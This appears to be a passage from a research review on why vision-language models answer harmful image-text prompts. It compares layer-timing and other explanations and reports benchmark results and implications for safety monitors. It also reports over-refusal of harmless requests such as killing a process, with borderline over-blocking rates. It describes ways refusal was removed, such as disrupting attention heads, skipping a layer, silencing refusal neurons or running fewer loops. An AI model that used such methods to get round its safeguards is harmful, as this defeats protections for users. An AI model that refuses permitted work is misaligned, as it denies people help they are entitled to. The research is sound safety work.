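Researchers could test the timing explanation directly, without the classifier, by back-patching the fused states for dangerous prompts that the model normally answers and checking whether it now refuses. They would also need to back-patch harmless prompts and try forward copies and random states of the same size, since any disruption might change the replies. The target layers should come before the safety heads so that those heads can use the new information.

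The later back-patching experiments that Nikankin and Venhoff ran on pictures measured correct answers, not refusals. Studies that measure refusal usually add a direction or copy states from a different prompt. Xiao and colleagues, for example, built their safety direction partly from openly harmful text, so their result doesn't show that a model's own later layers could supply the missing signal.

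*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) copies states from a harmless prompt into a harmful one and measures how much this changes the gap between the scores of the most probable refusal word and the most probable compliance word. This measure would suit a back-patching test because it could detect a partial shift towards refusal even if the reply stayed the same.

A back-patching experiment would still need to check the full reply, because suppressing an answer doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) compared matched runs in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either gave an answer or withheld it. The study copied internal states between the runs in both directions, then checked the generated text separately for the answer and for an explicit refusal. Restoring a refusal required changes that were more spread out than those needed to release an answer. If refusing harmful requests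 works the same way, back-patching a single layer could fail to produce a refusal even in a model whose only problem was late understanding.

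## Does the order of layers explain safety failures?

A model might answer a dangerous prompt because its refusal layers act before it has combined the picture with the question, or because its harm signal arises too late to change the reply.

### Two arguments about timing

The "too early" argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Certain layers settle whether the model refuses.
2. Those layers don't yet have the joint meaning of the text and the picture.
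3. Later layers have the joint meaning but don't start a refusal.
4. The model therefore answers prompts that are harmful only in combination.

Wang and colleagues defend the first two premises. For the third, they suggest that the later layers mainly produce language, which limits how much of the model's understanding reaches the reply.

The "too late" argument is shorter:

1. A refusal needs a strong enough harm signal by a certain depth.
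2. A picture delays that signal.
3. The signal therefore misses the deadline, and the model answers.

The main evidence for the delay comes from HiddenDetect, which tracks how close the last token's state is to refusal words.

Both arguments could be true of the same model, because the first concerns the components that start a refusal and the second concerns the signal that reaches the output. Suppose only the first 10 layers of a 32-layer model can start a refusal, and the model combines text and picture at layer 14. It answers the bleach prompt because nothing in the first 10 layers starts a refusal. Now suppose the picture shows a weapon and the text asks for a list of steps. The first 10 layers may detect the weapon and start a refusal, but the signal builds more slowly than it would if the weapon were described in words. If the signal becomes strong enough only at layer 24, and the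 opening of the reply is fixed by layer 20, the model answers this prompt too.

### Which layers settle a refusal?

There is fairly good evidence that refusals depend on a limited group of layers. Freezing five to nine layers protected text models during fine-tuning, and disrupting five attention heads removed many refusals in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that refusal in text models depends on a short run of consecutive layers, while producing harmful replies involves many more.

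But the layers that matter for safety often aren't early. *Tripwire* (2026) found almost no safety neurons in the early layers of three text models. In Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, their number peaked at layers 12 to 16 of 32 (38% to 50% of the depth). In Qwen2.5-7B, most were in layers 15 to 21 of 28 (54% to 75%). In the vision-language models that Fu and colleagues tested, the layers whose removal damaged safety most were also near the middle. LLaVA-1.5-7B can answer simple questions about a picture from about 44% of its depth, so middle layers may already have access to some of the combined meaning of the image and text.

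Even if everything later depends on the early heads, that only makes them a source of information for the decision.

Redundancy also makes it hard to find the layers that determine refusal. When Li, Zhang and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-VL-7B for neurons that drive refusals of harmful text, they found 76. Silencing those exposed another 22, and silencing both groups exposed 7 more. Across ten models, the first search found only 38% to 78% of the final total. So a late layer whose removal has no effect might still be able to produce a refusal when others fail. But redundancy can't explain away a large effect, such as the one from disrupting five early heads.

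### Do later layers start refusals?

The claim that later layers don't start refusals is the weakest part of the "too early" argument. Weng and colleagues found that late MLP blocks write much of the refusal signal in text models. Kompella and Mahajan found that the size of the hidden-state change that accompanies a refusal in Sarvam-30B grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. These results show which layers write the refusal signal, but earlier layers could still determine whether the model refuses. Hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude with depth, which exaggerates the increase.

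Interventions are more informative. Li and Harris turned a refusal into a harmful answer by skipping layer 21 of 32, so at least some refusals need a late layer. Fu and colleagues applied their defence at different depths in two models. In LLaVA-OneVision, attack success averaged 26.8% with the defence in layers 1 to 12, 21.7% in layers 16 to 24 and 23.8% in layers 25 to 35. In Qwen2.5-VL, the averages for early, middle and late layers were all between 11.5% and 13.8%. The differences are small, but there is no sign that a defence applied in the second half of the network comes too late.

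Xiao and colleagues provide the best evidence. When they added a safety direction at layer 16 of 36, Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe replies to many prompts whose image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. The model's later layers can therefore respond to a suitable signal, though in this experiment the researchers supplied it.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies text models that run the same layers several times. In Ouro-1.4B, harmfulness was almost as easy to detect after one loop as at full depth (an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.982). But the direction that produces refusal hadn't settled after one loop, and running fewer loops weakened refusal faster than it weakened the recognition of harm. In these models, refusal develops after recognition.

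Later layers can also weaken a signal. When Kompella and Mahajan added a harm direction in a single pass, it lost its effect before the output. The presence or absence of an early harm signal therefore doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

### Does a picture delay the signal past a deadline?

The evidence for a deadline is thin. It comes mainly from one text model, Sarvam-30B, where adding the harm direction had much less effect from layer 14 of 19 onwards. Any deadline could fall at a different depth in other models. A model can also begin to comply and then refuse, so missing the deadline for the first word doesn't always prevent a refusal.

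The delay itself is clearer, but HiddenDetect's later peaks were also lower, so a weak signal could explain the same failures.

Pictures also don't always make a model less safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, refused 99.6% of Li, Zhang and colleagues' openly harmful requests without a picture and 98.1% with a harmful picture. If pictures delay the harm signal in this model, the delay has little effect when the text is openly harmful. It could still matter when only the picture is harmful, but the model still refused 93.4% of those requests.

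The thinking version of the same model refused only 50.8% of them. Either timing argument would lead us to expect it to refuse more, because a model that reasons in words can feed a late conclusion back into its first layer. The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an extra pass.

### Harm that a model recognises but doesn't act on

Timing may not be the problem if a model recognises harm early enough and answers anyway. Li and Harris found text prompts that a probe flagged as harmful at layer 20 of 32 but that the model answered. Layer 20 could have been too late, but that explanation is less convincing for the refusal that depended on layer 21, because the probe had strongly flagged that prompt at layer 16.

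In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) studied prompts whose text and image are harmful only together. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse such prompts. Directions in layers 14 to 27, the second half of the network, separated dangerous combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly, but removing these directions mostly left refusal intact. Removing the most widely used kind of direction lowered the share of safe replies by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for random directions. Some methods had larger effects but made many replies incoherent.

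Lee and colleagues conclude that recognition and refusal are causally separate. However, their comparison, which replaced the picture, the question or both with harmless versions, doesn't prove that the directions represent joint meaning. If a direction adds one point for the original picture and one for the original question, the dangerous combination scores 2 and the others score 0 or 1. The direction then separates them perfectly without representing what the picture and question mean together. The refusal could also depend on a remaining copy of the removed information, since Jiang's experiments with small models showed that information often survives elsewhere after researchers remove one direction.

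The trained model gave safe replies to 76% of the dangerous combinations in this test and answered most of the harmless prompts. It's hard to see how it could do both if refusals depended only on layers without joint meaning. The second half of the network does appear to register harm without controlling refusal, which could be read as support for the "too early" argument.

### Three rival explanations

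Another possible explanation is that the model represents the harm in time, but the signal doesn't trigger a refusal. In that case, an earlier signal wouldn't help, whereas the "too late" argument implies that it would.

In Xu and colleagues' explanation, images produce hidden states unlike those produced by text, so refusal layers that learned from text don't respond to pictures. Information from an image could therefore reach these layers on time and still have no effect.

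Perhaps the model never learned to refuse this kind of prompt because its training data lacked examples. To test this, Lee and colleagues generated two questions for each of 700 photographs, one harmless and one dangerous only when paired with the photograph. They fine-tuned two models on these 1,400 examples. On SIUO, a separate set of prompts in which the image and the text are each harmless alone, safe replies rose from 26.3% to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 13.2% to 73.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

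This is strong evidence against the idea that the order of layers permanently prevents refusal, especially because LLaVA-1.5-7B is one of the models Wang and colleagues studied. The original models may still have had a timing problem, because training could have made the joint meaning available earlier or taught later layers to act on it. Measuring the layers before and after training would help to settle this. The scores may also be somewhat too high, since Qwen3-VL-32B both generated the training examples and judged the replies.

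### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for a model that fails for only one of these reasons. "How do I kill the process?" is an example of the first kind of prompt, and the bleach prompt is an example of the last.

| Explanation | Alarming word, harmless meaning | Openly harmful text | Harmless text, harmful image | Two harmless halves, harmful whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
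| Refusal layers act too early | Wrongly refuses | Refuses | Refuses only if early layers detect the danger in the picture | Answers |
| Harm signal arrives too late | No special prediction | Refuses | Answers, with a late harm signal | Answers, with a harm signal that is probably later still |
| Recognition cut off from refusal | May refuse despite a weak harm signal | May answer despite a strong harm signal | Answers despite a strong, timely harm signal | Answers despite a strong, timely harm signal |
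| Image states unlike text states | No special prediction | Refuses | Answers, but refuses a caption with the same content | Answers, but refuses a text-only version |
| Missing training examples | Wrongly refuses unless training included similar harmless requests | Refuses | Answers until training includes such pictures | Answers until training includes such combinations |

All five explanations predict failures on the bleach prompt, and four predict that a model will usually refuse openly harmful text. Finding this pattern on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the order of layers caused it. Llorente-Saguer similarly argues that output alone doesn't show whether a model missed the harm or recognised it but failed to refuse.

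If refusal layers act before the model understands the sentence, the word "kill" in a harmless request about killing a process might trigger a refusal before "process" can prevent it. But in the text models that Zhao and colleagues studied, most of the harmless requests that were refused were already represented as harmless at the last word of the instruction, before the refusal appeared. This fits a faulty link between recognition and refusal better than it fits refusal before understanding.

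Comparing a model's answers to a harmful image with its answers to a caption of that image can reveal a problem specific to images. MiniCPM-2.6, for example, gave more unsafe answers to prompts with pictures than to text-only versions of the same prompts. Either a delay or a mismatch between image and text states could explain this result, and a probe trained on prompts with images could help distinguish the two.

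### When the text gives the picture away

Many benchmarks don't test what a model does with a picture, because the text already reveals the danger. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. For a text $T$, an image $I$ and a safety judge $J$, leakage occurs when

$$J(T,I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}.$$

A safety classifier judged the text-image pairs in four earlier test sets. In one, SafeBench, it labelled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and 54.4% of all pairs were also unsafe from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point in all four sets.

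This probably overstates the leakage, because the test counts only harm that the judge detects. In another set, the judge labelled just 30.9% of the pairs unsafe. If the judge relies mainly on text, it would miss the pairs in which the danger comes from the picture.

The training results are more convincing. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone raised its safety rate on SafeBench from 50.6% to 96.4%, while three methods that used pictures reached between 96.4% and 99.2%. Hu, Liu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 pairs, each combining harmless-looking text with a picture that may be dangerous or seem harmless. On these pairs, training with pictures worked better than training with text alone. We would expect this if models lack relevant training examples, but it would also fit a mismatch between image and text states.

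### Can models judge the combination when asked?

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested joint meaning more systematically. Their 8,187 pairs each combine a real photograph with a written query. People rated the photograph, the query and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, for example a chemistry textbook paired with a question about what its mixtures could make. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred.

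The researchers asked models to classify each combination of picture and text. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when the picture and the text were each safe but the combination was unsafe.

These failures are awkward for both timing arguments. Each argument assumes that the model eventually understands the danger but can't use that understanding to refuse. Here the models only had to report whether the combination was unsafe, and they often couldn't. In 34% of the errors, the model had classified both halves correctly and still got the combination wrong. (Some of these errors may be false alarms, since the figure covers all three ratings.)

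Step-by-step reasoning should help if the joint meaning of the picture and text forms too late in a single pass. When Palaskar and colleagues prompted models to assess the picture, the text and then the combination, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3 to 51.4. Gemini-2.5's score didn't improve, going from 65.3 to 64.3. Timing could therefore be part of the problem for some models, but the instructions may also help simply by prompting the model to assess the combination.

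In a simpler test that counted borderline content as safe, GPT-5 scored 74.6, Gemini-2.5 70.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.3, compared with 91.0 for people. These are the newer models in the study, all from 2025. In the same paper, GPT-5 identified only 42.4% of the VLSBench pairs as unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 33.7%.

A higher score on VLSBench isn't necessarily better, because all its examples are unsafe and a model that flags everything would score 100%. GLM-4.1V flagged 72.5% of VLSBench, but its F1 score on VLSU was 51.9, compared with about 49 for labelling every pair unsafe.

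Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusals under different instructions. Gemini-1.5, which newer models have since superseded, refused 62.4% of borderline prompts and 90.8% of unsafe ones when the instructions emphasised harmlessness. When they emphasised helpfulness, it over-blocked much less, refusing only 10.4% of borderline prompts, but it also refused only 53.9% of unsafe ones. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse on both measures with the helpfulness instructions than with the harmlessness ones, refusing more borderline prompts (30.7% instead of 23.4%) and fewer unsafe ones (57.5% instead of 71.2%).

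### Scoring understanding apart from refusal

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to using models' behaviour to tell the explanations apart. It tests assistants that see through a user's camera, as smart glasses do. Its benchmark, STOU, pairs short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful requests in speech and text.

The researchers first recorded whether each model refused. Warnings and safe alternatives counted as refusals if they withheld harmful help. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm, who would suffer and how. A model counted as understanding the request if it identified the action and enough of the harm. The table shows how often five of the models understood and refused.

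| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Didn't understand, refused | Didn't understand, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |

Across the nine models in this test, refusal rates were 50.2% for requests that a model understood and 24.4% for the rest. Understanding seems to help, but it's far from sufficient. (Models that understand more may also have had better safety training, although the rates for Gemini alone are almost the same.)

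The most common failure in all seven open models was answering a request without understanding it. Neither timing argument explains those failures well, because the models couldn't identify the danger even when the researchers asked about it directly. For Gemini and Muse Spark, about 62% of unsafe answers were to requests the models had understood. Those failures could come from bad timing or from a weak connection between recognition and refusal.

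Asking about harm in separate questions is a limitation, because a model may understand harm when asked about it but not while preparing an ordinary answer. Many of the requests are also openly harmful, so the results can't be applied directly to prompts whose two parts are each harmless on their own.

The results for different victims are more relevant to the bleach prompt. Gemini understood 84.4% of the requests that endangered another person in view, but only 46.8% of those that endangered the user, which models often judged completely harmless. Han and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. The problem would then be what the models count as harm, rather than when they detect it.

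### Consequences for monitoring and training

If refusal layers act before the model has combined the text and picture, a monitor should read the layers after they have been combined. A monitor on earlier layers would miss the same harmful combinations that the model misses. Training should either teach later layers to start a refusal or make the combined meaning form in earlier layers.

If the harm signal appears too late, a monitor needs to cover a range of depths, and the system should check the monitor's result before showing any of the reply. Training could also reward an earlier signal. In the looped text models, safety training at randomly chosen depths roughly tripled the measured gap in refusals after one loop, compared with training only the final loop, and did not reduce accuracy at full depth. Nobody has shown that such training would correct a delay caused by pictures.

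Monitoring works best when the link between recognizing harm and refusing is weak, because the harm signal is already there. The system could block a reply when that signal is strong, even if the model is about to answer. Training such as HARC could strengthen the link.

When image states differ from text states, a monitor trained only on text may miss the same pictures that the refusal layers miss, so it would need training examples with images. Training the model could bring image states closer to those of captions, as TGA does, but a caption of the bleach bottle still wouldn't reveal the danger without the user's question.

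Without training examples, the model may have no harm signal for a monitor to read. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, found that most of the eight models they tested could perceive unsafe concepts in pictures but sometimes classified them as safe. A monitor that detects only a weapon or a bottle of bleach would raise false alarms on harmless questions about them.

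New training examples should therefore include the same pictures with harmless questions, as Lee and colleagues' set does. Even with those examples, their Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless VLGuard prompts rose from 0.2% to 7.0%. Refusal also isn't always the best answer. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) gives credit for safe completions, which help with the harmless part of a request but not the dangerous part. A useful reply to the bleach prompt would warn the user not to drink it and explain what to do if they already had.
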